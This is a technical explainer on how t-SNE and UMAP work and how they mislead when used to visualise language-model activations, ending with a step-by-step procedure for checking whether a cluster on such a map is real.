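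The Student-t distribution's heavy tail gives points more room to spread out on the map. Ignoring normalisation, a normal distribution's affinity exp(−d²) falls to half its maximum at a map distance of 0.83 and to 1% at 2.1. The Student-t affinity falls to half at 1 and to 1% at 9.9. Close neighbours stay about as close as they would with a normal distribution, while moderately distant points can be almost five times as far apart without being pulled closer.

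### Which errors cost most

t-SNE chooses the positions that minimise the KL divergence from the original affinities to the map's:

loss = Σ_{i≠j} p_ij ln(p_ij / q_ij)

To see which errors this penalises, take one pair of points and suppose that all the other pairs share the remaining probability in the right proportions:

| Affinity of the pair, p | Affinity on the map, q | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.37 |
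| 0.1 | 0.000001 | 1.06 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| 0.000001 | 0.1 | 0.11 |

In the first two rows, the map separates true neighbours, and the loss grows without limit as q approaches 0. In the last two, the map places distant points together. The pair's own term, p ln(p/q), is almost 0 because p is almost 0. The loss rises only because the pair takes up probability that other pairs should have, which adds at most −ln(1 − 0.1) ≈ 0.105 here. t-SNE therefore does much more to preserve small distances than large ones.

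### Attraction and repulsion

The gradient of the loss with respect to one point's position is

∂loss/∂y_i = 4 Σ_j (p_ij − q_ij)(y_i − y_j) / (1 + ‖y_i − y_j‖²)

Gradient descent moves the point in the direction opposite to the gradient. The terms with p_ij pull it towards its neighbours, since p_ij is close to 0 for all other points. The terms with q_ij push it away from every point on the map.

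If the map is an exact copy of the three points on the line, the map affinities are 0.313 for A and B, 0.125 for A and C, and 0.063 for B and C. The attractions on C add up to 0.286 and the repulsions to 0.275, so C moves slightly towards the other two. t-SNE therefore changes an exact copy even when it doesn't have to reduce the number of dimensions.

Each step also continues part of the previous one, which is called momentum:

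y(t+1) = y(t) − η ∂loss/∂y + α (y(t) − y(t−1))

Here η is the step size and α the amount of momentum. (Van der Maaten and Hinton print a plus sign before η, which would increase the loss.)

During the first steps, t-SNE multiplies every p_ij by a constant. This early exaggeration strengthens the attraction, so neighbours gather into tight clumps, and the empty space between the clumps lets them move past each other. The 2008 paper used a factor of 4 for 50 steps. Modern software uses 12 for 250 steps, according to *Attraction-Repulsion Spectrum in Neighbor Embeddings* by Böhm, Berens and Kobak (2020).

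Böhm and colleagues also tried leaving the exaggeration on throughout. They placed 20 clusters in a row in 50 dimensions and started from a random layout. Ordinary t-SNE showed 20 separate clusters but lost their order. With an exaggeration of 30, t-SNE recovered the order, but the clusters almost disappeared. Anyone looking for a continuous progression, such as a change over training, should therefore try more than one exaggeration setting.

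### What UMAP does differently

UMAP starts from a graph that links each point to its k nearest neighbours, usually 15. The similarity of a point to one of these neighbours is

μ(i→j) = exp(−(‖x_i − x_j‖ − r_i) / σ_i)

where r_i is the distance to the nearest neighbour, which therefore always has a similarity of 1. UMAP sets σ_i so that the point's similarities add up to log₂ k. Points outside the k nearest get 0. It then combines the two directions by adding them and subtracting their product, so similarities of 0.5 and 0.4 become a single μ_ij of 0.7.

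On the map, the similarity is ν_ij = 1 / (1 + a‖y_i − y_j‖^(2b)), with a ≈ 1.6 and b ≈ 0.9 by default. This is close to t-SNE's formula, but without the division by a total. UMAP's published loss is a cross-entropy that treats each pair as a separate yes/no question:

loss = −Σ [μ_ij ln ν_ij + (1 − μ_ij) ln(1 − ν_ij)]

This loss would penalise both kinds of error equally. A pair with μ = 1 and ν = 0.01 would add 4.6 to the loss, and so would a pair with μ = 0 and ν = 0.99.

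Computing the repulsion between all pairs would be slow, so UMAP uses negative sampling. Each time it pulls two linked points together, it pushes one of them away from five random points by default.

### The loss UMAP really optimises

This shortcut changes the loss, as Damrich and Hamprecht (2021) show in *On UMAP's true loss function*. The average effect of the sampling is to minimise

−Σ [μ_ij ln ν_ij + ((s_i + s_j) m / 2n) ln(1 − ν_ij)]

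where s_i is the sum of a point's similarities, typically about log₂ 15 ≈ 3.9. (Strictly, this holds for a version that also moves the random points, which gives similar maps.) For 10,000 points, the weight on repulsion is about 3.9 × 5 / 10,000 ≈ 0.002, while the published loss gives unlinked pairs a weight of 1.

With so little repulsion, the best map similarity for a linked pair is almost 1, whatever its original similarity μ. The best value is μ / (μ + 0.002), which is 0.996 for μ = 0.5 and 0.98 for μ = 0.1. UMAP's original similarities therefore have nearly the same effect as marking which pairs are linked.

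Damrich and Hamprecht tested this on gene activity in roundworm cells by inverting the similarities, so that each cell's farthest linked neighbour counted most. The map looked much the same, and they thought it slightly better. They also ran UMAP on 1,000 points from a flat ring, starting from the correct layout, and it narrowed the ring until it was almost a line. So a thin curve in a UMAP plot may be a broad band in activation space.

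The weak repulsion also explains why UMAP's clusters are usually tighter than t-SNE's. Böhm and colleagues found that UMAP maps resemble t-SNE maps with a constant exaggeration of about 4. *From t-SNE to UMAP with contrastive learning* (Damrich, Böhm and colleagues, 2022) traces the difference to the total in the denominator of q_ij. In t-SNE, the layout determines this total, which is usually between 50n and 100n. UMAP's negative sampling in effect fixes it at n(n − 1)/2m, or about 7,000n for 70,000 points. Linked points have to move closer together to match this larger total.

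For 1,000 points, the same formula gives only about 100n, so the two methods should differ less on the small datasets common in interpretability. However, the range for t-SNE comes from larger datasets.

### The starting layout

Both methods can produce different maps depending on where the points start, because their losses have many local minima. The starting positions mainly affect the large-scale arrangement. Suppose a dataset has three equally large groups, and the affinities between groups are practically 0. Swapping two groups on the map hardly changes the loss, even if one of them is much closer to the third in activation space. Gradient descent therefore does little to correct a wrong arrangement, and the map tends to keep its initial one.

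Van der Maaten and Hinton started t-SNE from random positions close to the origin. UMAP starts by default from Laplacian eigenmaps, a layout based on eigenvectors of the neighbour graph. UMAP's users have often credited it with preserving global structure better than t-SNE, but Damrich and Hamprecht cite work in which Kobak and Linderman attribute this difference to the starting layout. t-SNE also preserved more global structure when it had a similar start.

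t-SNE often starts from the first two principal components. The broad arrangement of the map then comes largely from PCA, including any distortion caused by outliers or irrelevant high-variance directions. Rerunning t-SNE from a different starting layout shows which parts of the arrangement depend on that choice.

### Why a map has no direction to steer

Each axis of a PCA plot is a direction in activation space that a researcher can add to activations or remove from them. t-SNE and UMAP don't provide such directions because they adjust the positions y_i directly instead of learning a function from activations to positions.

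The axes have no meaning either, because both losses depend only on distances within the map, and rotating the map doesn't change those distances. Even if the rotation is fixed, a direction on the map need not match one direction in the model. Moving right might correspond to a change of language in one cluster and a change of tense in another.

Parametric versions of both methods learn a function by training a neural network to produce the positions. Damrich and colleagues used a network with three hidden layers. Such a network can place new activations on an existing map, but it isn't linear. Its Jacobian at an activation gives a direction that moves that activation to the right on the map, so this direction can differ between activations.

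A researcher can still use a map to plan an intervention. If two groups look distinct, the researcher can steer the model with the difference between the groups' mean activations. The map only helps to choose the groups, since the steering direction is computed from the original activations.

### Clusters that t-SNE provably keeps

t-SNE does come with a guarantee. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, summarise proofs by Linderman and Steinerberger and by Arora and colleagues that if the data consist of round, sufficiently well-separated clusters, gradient descent produces a map with separate clusters too. Early exaggeration is an important part of the explanation. Cai and Ma proved that, for large datasets, this phase is equivalent to spectral clustering, which groups points using eigenvectors of their affinities.

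A point's cluster on the map is more trustworthy than the identity of the points right next to it. Van der Maaten and Hinton mapped 6,000 images of handwritten digits with t-SNE and classified each by its nearest neighbour. The error rate was 5.13% on the map and 5.75% with the original 784 pixels. The map's affinities also drew on 54,000 other images, which may explain the improvement. When Böhm and colleagues mapped all 70,000 digits, only 34% of a point's 15 nearest neighbours remained among its 15 nearest on the map. This fell to 12% with an exaggeration of 4, which produces a map similar to UMAP's.

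Real activations may not meet the conditions of the proofs. Bergam and colleagues cite a study in which t-SNE failed to show clear clusters in real datasets, even after reasonable tuning. These datasets did not have the separation the proofs require. The proofs also guarantee only that well-separated clusters in the data will appear in the map, which doesn't rule out false clusters or hidden outliers.

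## Where t-SNE and UMAP mislead, and how to check a plot

t-SNE can draw clusters in data that has none. In *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016) drew 500 random points from a normal distribution in 100 dimensions and mapped them with a perplexity of 2. The map showed dramatic clumps. At that setting each point has only about two effective neighbours, so t-SNE pulls it towards whichever points happen to be nearest, and these chance pairings build up into clumps. At a perplexity of 30, the same points spread evenly across the map. This is closer to the truth, because random points in 100 dimensions are all about equally far apart.

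Other simulations in the article started from data with real structure, which t-SNE distorted:

- **Size.** One cluster was ten times as spread out as another, but both looked about the same size on the map. Because its widths adapt, t-SNE enlarges dense regions and shrinks sparse ones.
- **Distance.** Among three clusters, one pair was five times as far apart as another pair. With 50 points per cluster, a perplexity of 50 showed this, but lower values made all three clusters look equally far apart. With 200 points per cluster, none of the perplexities in the test gave a good result.
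- **Shape.** Two groups of 75 points shared a centre in 50 dimensions, and one was 50 times as tightly packed as the other. At a perplexity of 50, the wide group became a ring around the tight one. Its points don't lie on a circle. They are just all about equally far from the tight group.
- **Connection.** A knotted loop in three dimensions came out whole in two of five runs at a perplexity of 2. The other three runs broke it in different ways. At a perplexity of 50, all five runs agreed.

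A ring on a t-SNE map is therefore weak evidence for a circular feature like the weekday circle, which researchers found with PCA and then tested with interventions.

### Very different data can give the same map

Adding a constant to every squared distance leaves t-SNE's affinities unchanged. Take the earlier point A, whose neighbours B and C are at squared distances 1 and 4. Adding 100 makes these 101 and 104, and with the same width (2σ² = 1), the affinity for B is

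e^(−101) / (e^(−101) + e^(−104)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−3)) = 0.953

as before, because the factor e^(−100) cancels. The perplexity stays the same too, so t-SNE has no reason to choose a different width. But C used to be twice as far from A as B was, and now it is only 1.5% farther (10.20 against 10.05).

The main result of Bergam and colleagues follows from this. They measure the strength of clusters by the silhouette score, which for one point is

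(b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the point's average distance to the rest of its own cluster and b its average distance to the nearest other cluster. The average over all points runs from −1 to 1, and a score near 0 means that the clusters are hardly separate. If every squared distance is 1 within clusters and 4 between them, the score is (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5. After we add 100 to each squared distance, it is 0.015.

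Bergam and colleagues prove that any clustered dataset has "impostors" like this one. An impostor's silhouette score can be as close to 0 as we like, yet t-SNE can converge to exactly the same maps for it as for the original. In the extreme case, the map has a perfect score of 1 while the data points are almost equidistant. The researchers also made an impostor of a real dataset, gene activity in 2,638 cells, and its map was hard to tell from the original's.

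The reverse problem is that nearly identical data can produce very different maps. The same paper starts from 200 points that are all the same distance apart and gets strikingly different maps by changing the squared distances by no more than 1%. It also proves that t-SNE can produce any of its possible maps from data this close to equidistant.

If each point moves a distance of √50 along its own direction, orthogonal to the data and to every other point's direction, every squared distance between points grows by the same constant, 50 + 50 = 100. Independent noise in many dimensions has nearly this effect, so t-SNE in effect subtracts the noise. Bergam and colleagues accept that this can be useful. When they increased the dimension of two normally distributed clusters from 250 to 4,000, the distances between points became more equal but the map hardly changed.

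An impostor dataset also keeps the order of each point's neighbours, so its clusters are weak but real. A t-SNE map can suggest that two groups exist, but it can't show how distinct they are. Running PCA first, as many researchers do, breaks the exact invariance, but in tests on 1,000 points from two clusters, datasets with very different silhouette scores still gave similar maps.

### Hidden outliers and harmful averages

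In t-SNE, each point's affinities add up to 1, however far the point is from the others, so even an extreme outlier is strongly attracted to a few points. Bergam and colleagues prove that on any finished t-SNE map of a large dataset, the gap between an outlier and the other points is at most about 3.27 times the diameter of the others, or 3.27 map units if that diameter is below 1. (Their text also gives the figure as 3.6, but the theorem has 3.266.) In their experiments, the gap was rarely more than 0.2 times the diameter, and some outliers ended up in the middle of the map.

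In one test on 5,050 records of financial activity, 50 of them fraudulent, PCA kept most of the fraudulent records apart from the rest, while t-SNE mixed them in.

Adding a point in the middle of the data distorts a t-SNE plot much more than adding a distant one. Bergam and colleagues ran t-SNE on 400 points from two clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and it separated the clusters cleanly. When they added a single point at the mean of the data, the clusters disappeared from the t-SNE plot, while the PCA plot barely changed. The same thing happened with 5,000 points.

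The mean does this because it has almost no noise. If every coordinate has a variance of 1 within a cluster, two points from the same cluster have a squared distance of about 4,000, since both contribute noise. A point's squared distance to its cluster's centre is only about 2,000. As long as the clusters are not too far apart, the overall mean is therefore the nearest neighbour of almost every point. It takes up much of their affinity, which leaves less for the other points in their cluster.

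The test closest to interpretability used 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics, each turned into a 1,024-dimensional vector by the language model RoBERTa. Bergam and colleagues added 220 artificial points, made by averaging cluster centres with random articles, and this halved the silhouette score of the real articles on the t-SNE map. Adding 1,100 distant outliers left the topic clusters intact.

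UMAP had similar weaknesses. It drew much the same clusters for the impostor dataset as for the real one, though in different positions, and it was just as unstable on nearly equidistant points. A single mean point harmed it less than it harmed t-SNE, but several mean points could change the shapes of the clusters. UMAP also hid distant outliers. It tended to put them deep inside clusters, whereas t-SNE left them at the edges, and on the news articles this could make the clusters worse.

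Bergam and colleagues did not test residual stream activations, so the rest of this paragraph is inference. Distances between activations vary more than distances between random points, but each activation still has a lot of variation of its own, which acts like the added constant. Tight clusters in a plot of activations therefore probably make the groups look more separate than they are.

Massive activations are likely to look like members of an ordinary cluster. In the earlier example of 1,000 activations, one had a length of 1,000, and its distance from the rest was more than 20 times their diameter. No t-SNE map could show that distance, whereas PCA used its whole first component for that one activation.

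The least obvious danger may be adding class means to the data matrix to mark them on the map, because these points could destroy the clusters. It is safer to map only the individual activations.

UMAP doesn't always hide outliers, though. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) reports that on some maps of LLaMa, a few stray points squeezed everything else into a small area. In one text sample, the only stray point among 90,068 hidden states was an MLP output at a full stop. The paper suggests that some stray points may be vectors of almost zero length, which have a nearly arbitrary direction. On every map, the outputs of attention blocks and MLPs formed separate regions, which is the paper's main finding.

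### What maps of language models can support

Interpretability papers often colour the points on a map by a property of the input, then interpret which colours separate. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) gave Qwen2-7B-Instruct the same problems in several languages and mapped the hidden states at each layer. The languages formed separate clusters near the input and output but mixed in the middle layers. The paper takes this to mean that the middle layers represent meaning in a more universal form.

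The clusters do support the modest claim that in the outer layers an activation's nearest neighbours are usually in the same language. The mixing is weaker evidence. Suppose one coordinate is near 1 for French and near −1 for English, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the other 767 coordinates each have a variance of 1. A linear probe could identify the language almost perfectly. But a difference in language adds only 4 to the squared distances between activations, which average about 1,534 with a standard deviation of about 78, so a map would show the two languages mixed together.

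Mixing also doesn't show that the model has matched meanings across languages. Because the prompts are translations of each other, you can test this directly, without a map, by measuring how often an activation's nearest neighbour in another language comes from the translation of the same prompt.

*The Shape of Addition* (2026) applied UMAP to hidden states from arithmetic prompts and found a region for each digit, with finer strands inside each region that reflect carrying. t-SNE showed the same pattern, which the paper calls strong evidence that the pattern is intrinsic to the residual stream. But the two methods are not independent checks, because UMAP behaves much like t-SNE with stronger attraction, so a chance pattern in the neighbours could appear in both.

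The first two principal components did not show the strands, and the paper infers from this that the structure is nonlinear. But those two components explain only 18% of the variance, so the strands could still be linear and lie along a later component, such as the third or tenth.

The paper also reports a trustworthiness of 0.9953 for UMAP and 0.9907 for t-SNE. Trustworthiness penalises false neighbours, which are points that are close on the map but not in the original space:

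T = 1 − [2 / (nk(2n − 3k − 1))] Σ (r_ij − k)

The sum is over all pairs in which j is among the k nearest points to i on the map but not in the original space, and r_ij is j's true rank among i's neighbours. A random map scores about 0.5, but a map can score near 1 even when all its neighbours are wrong. With 10,000 points and k = 10, if every neighbour on the map is really the 57th nearest, T is still 1 − 94/19,969 = 0.9953. A high trustworthiness shows that neighbours on the map come from roughly the right region, which is enough for the digit regions but not necessarily for fine strands.

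*Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) uses UMAP more cautiously, as a supplement to two other methods. For each layer of three models, it tried neighbour settings from 3 to 12 and kept the most trustworthy map, rather than the one that looked best. It then compared the maps with ANEW, a set of people's emotional ratings of English words. The match was significant at p < 0.05 in 34 of 80 layers in LLaMA-3-70B, 10 of 32 in Mistral-7B and 41 of 42 in Gemma-2-9B, where about 4, 2 and 2 would pass by chance. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so they aren't independent confirmations, but the ratings at least come from outside the model and the map.

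Two UMAP runs can arrange the same SAE features differently, so a difference between two maps may not reflect a difference between the models. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) studies models that detect suicidal ideation in text and uses UMAP to map the directions from which an SAE rebuilds activations. It reasonably describes the map as exploratory and doesn't use it to define groups of features. But it proposes comparing the maps of models trained on different data to see how the arrangement of risk-related features changes. Comparing the cosines between those features within each model would avoid relying on UMAP's layout.

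*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) follows the sensible rule of relying only on patterns that depend on which points are near each other both on the map and in the original space. It also mentions that its patterns are large, which is less reassuring because UMAP preserves large-scale arrangement least reliably.

### Whether scientists should use these maps at all

Biologists have argued about these plots for longer than interpretability researchers have. In single-cell genomics, each point is a cell and its coordinates are the activity of thousands of genes. *The specious art of single-cell genomics* (Chari and Pachter, 2023) compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours before and after mapping, using the Jaccard distance. This is the fraction of cells on either list that appear on only one of them. It averaged more than 0.7 for t-SNE and UMAP, which corresponds to fewer than 14 shared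 neighbours out of 30.

They also found that maps could make data look more or less mixed than it was. Two methods of merging datasets mixed the cells about equally well in the original space, but UMAP showed the datasets as well mixed for one method and separate for the other. This is directly relevant to the claim about languages in the middle layers of Qwen.

In their best-known argument, Chari and Pachter trained a neural network to arrange cells in the shape of an elephant while keeping distances as accurate as it could. The elephant preserved the distances between cell types about as well as t-SNE and UMAP did, and it preserved the spread within each type better. They concluded that the shapes on t-SNE and UMAP maps are arbitrary, and that the maps are counterproductive even for exploring data, because a user can't tell which features come from the data and which from the method. Someone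 who keeps adjusting the settings until the map looks right may only be confirming what they already believed.

Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced the elephant's scores but objected that both measures concern distances, which t-SNE and UMAP aren't designed to preserve. They used measures based on neighbours instead. Predicting a cell's type from its neighbours was correct more than 90% of the time on the t-SNE and UMAP maps, against less than 62% for the elephant and for the first two principal components. t-SNE and UMAP also kept more than 15% of each cell's ten nearest neighbours, while the elephant and the principal components kept less than 5%.

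The cell types in these datasets came from clustering the same cells, which could have favoured maps that show clusters. So Lause and colleagues repeated the comparison on simulated cells with known types, and got the same result. This answers the elephant argument well. They said they were not addressing the rest of the critique, so the finding about mixing stands.

In one of their results, the cell types had much higher silhouette scores on the t-SNE and UMAP maps than in the original space. Lause and colleagues take this as a sign that distances in high dimensions are a poor guide and perhaps not worth preserving. Bergam and colleagues would call it exaggeration. The extra separation is helpful when the labels are known to be right, because it makes them easier to see, but it is misleading when the map is the only reason to believe in the groups, as is the case at the start of most discoveries.

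The review by de Bodt and colleagues defends maps as a source of hypotheses. It compares them to microscopes, which can reveal something nobody was looking for. Its authors' own examples include a cluster of retracted papers in a map of abstracts, as well as duplicated samples and incorrect labels. But the review also says that a map should not support definitive scientific claims, and that regression, classification and clustering belong in higher dimensions. (Its many authors include Kobak and Leland McInnes, one of UMAP's creators, so it isn't a neutral verdict.)

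Researchers often don't follow this advice. In *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains*, Cashman, Keller and colleagues (2025) examined 71 papers from biology, chemistry, physics and business and found that misinterpretations were common, particularly of the plots.

On balance, the case for using maps to generate hypotheses is stronger in interpretability than in biology, because a researcher can change an activation and rerun the model in seconds, while testing a hypothesis about cells can take months. The case for publishing a map as evidence is no stronger in interpretability than in biology.

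### A procedure for checking a map

Suppose a t-SNE map of 1,000 activations, each from a different text, shows a separate island made up mostly of legal documents. These checks go from the map back to the model:

1. Compare the map with the original activations.
2. Repeat it with other seeds, starting layouts and perplexities.
3. Repeat it on subsets of the texts, or with a little noise added.
4. Run the same analysis on data without structure.
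5. Look for the group in the original space.
6. Change the activations and see whether the output changes.

**Comparing the map with the activations** takes three measures. The first is neighbour overlap,

overlap = (1/n) Σ_i |N_i ∩ M_i| / k

where N_i contains the k nearest neighbours of point i in activation space and M_i its k nearest on the map. If they have four of ten neighbours in common, that point scores 0.4. A random map would score k/(n − 1), which is about 1% here.

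The second is the correlation between distances in activation space, d, and distances on the map, e, over all pairs of points:

r = Σ (d − d̄)(e − ē) / √(Σ (d − d̄)² Σ (e − ē)²)

If r is low, you can infer little from the gaps between islands. Even if r is high, the map can still distort them. For example, if three activations lie at 0, 1 and 10 on a line and the map puts them at 0, 1 and 3, r is 0.91, but the second gap has shrunk from nine times the first to twice the first.

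De Bodt and colleagues point out that nobody knows the best score a map of a given dataset could achieve, so a single score is hard to judge. Computing the same measures for a PCA plot of the same activations gives a point of comparison. In their tests on four datasets, t-SNE kept the most near neighbours, while PCA and multidimensional scaling, a distance-preserving method, had the highest correlations.

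Of the three measures, only the silhouette score detects the exaggeration that Bergam and colleagues describe. Adding a constant to all squared distances leaves the order of neighbours unchanged and usually has little effect on the correlation, so the other two measures don't detect it. If the legal texts have a silhouette score of 0.8 on the map and 0.02 in activation space, the island represents a slight tendency to cluster rather than a separate group.

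**Changing the settings** shows which features depend on them. Perplexities of 5, 30 and 100 would be a reasonable range for 1,000 points. The perplexity always has to be smaller than the number of points, and Wattenberg and colleagues warn that strangely pinched shapes usually mean that the optimisation stopped too early. Since maps can differ by a rotation or a change of scale, one has to align them before comparing positions. Procrustes alignment finds the shift t, scale s and rotation R that minimise

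Σ_i ‖y_i − (s y′_i R + t)‖²

where y_i and y′_i are the positions of the same point on two maps. The remainder measures how much the maps disagree.

**Changing the data** is necessary because a map can be stable across random seeds and still fit noise. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) ran UMAP up to 1,000 times on each of 31 datasets and found that stability varied widely. On one artificial dataset, even the number of visible clusters changed from run to run. On points from a three-dimensional normal distribution, which has no clusters, the runs were almost identical, but all showed the same false patches of high and low density. A new seed changes the random steps of the optimisation but barely changes the neighbour graph, so any accidental pattern in the graph appears in every run.

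The paper proposes adding noise to the data or leaving some of it out before each run, then aligning the maps and taking the median position of every point. Noise of 1% or 5% reduced the false patterns with little effect on the usual quality measures. Adding more noise or leaving data out made the maps worse at preserving near neighbours but often better at preserving the overall arrangement. For activations, it makes sense to leave out whole texts, which also shows whether the island depends on a few of them.

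The paper justifies using a median map instead of a mean map on the grounds that every median position occurs in at least one run. This isn't true if the median is taken separately for each coordinate. If a point is at (0, 1), (1, 0) and (2, 2) in three runs, its median position is (1, 1), which doesn't occur in any of them.

Running the method on **data without structure** shows which patterns it produces on its own. The simplest way to make such data is to shuffle each column of the data matrix separately, as in parallel analysis. A stricter comparison uses random points from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as the activations, which also preserves their principal components. If these points form islands too, the legal island needs evidence beyond the plot.

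**Looking for the group in the original space** means clustering and classifying the activations themselves, or their leading principal components. Clustering positions on the map would only recover groups the map already shows. Chari and Pachter add that common software builds the clusters and the map from the same neighbour graph, in which case their agreement is little evidence that the group is real. A method that doesn't use the graph, such as k-means (which assigns each point to the nearest of k centres), is a better check.

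For classification, one can label each held-out text by a majority vote of its nearest neighbours in activation space. The accuracy has to beat that of always guessing the most common label. If 20% of the texts are legal documents, always guessing "not legal" is right 80% of the time. Shuffling the labels and repeating the classification shows how much the accuracy varies by chance.

Sometimes the puzzle is a group that researchers expected but can't see. van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich (2025), in *Why Can't I See My Clusters?*, separate two possible causes by checking the neighbour graph before t-SNE or UMAP draws anything. The precision of a point is

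(total weight of its links to points with the same label) / (total weight of all its links)

If a legal text has links of weight 1, 0.5 and 0.5 to other legal texts and one of 0.5 to a recipe, its precision is 2/2.5 = 0.8. Recall is the share of the other legal texts that it has links to. Both measures matter because larger neighbourhoods tend to lower precision, while very small ones leave too few links to hold a group together. If the graph doesn't connect the legal texts, the cause is the data, the labels or the neighbour setting. If the graph connects them but the map still scatters them, the cause is the drawing step.

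**An intervention** tests whether the model uses the difference. The researcher adds the difference between the two groups' mean activations to the model's activations on new non-legal texts and measures how the logits of legal terms change, using a random vector of equal length as a control.
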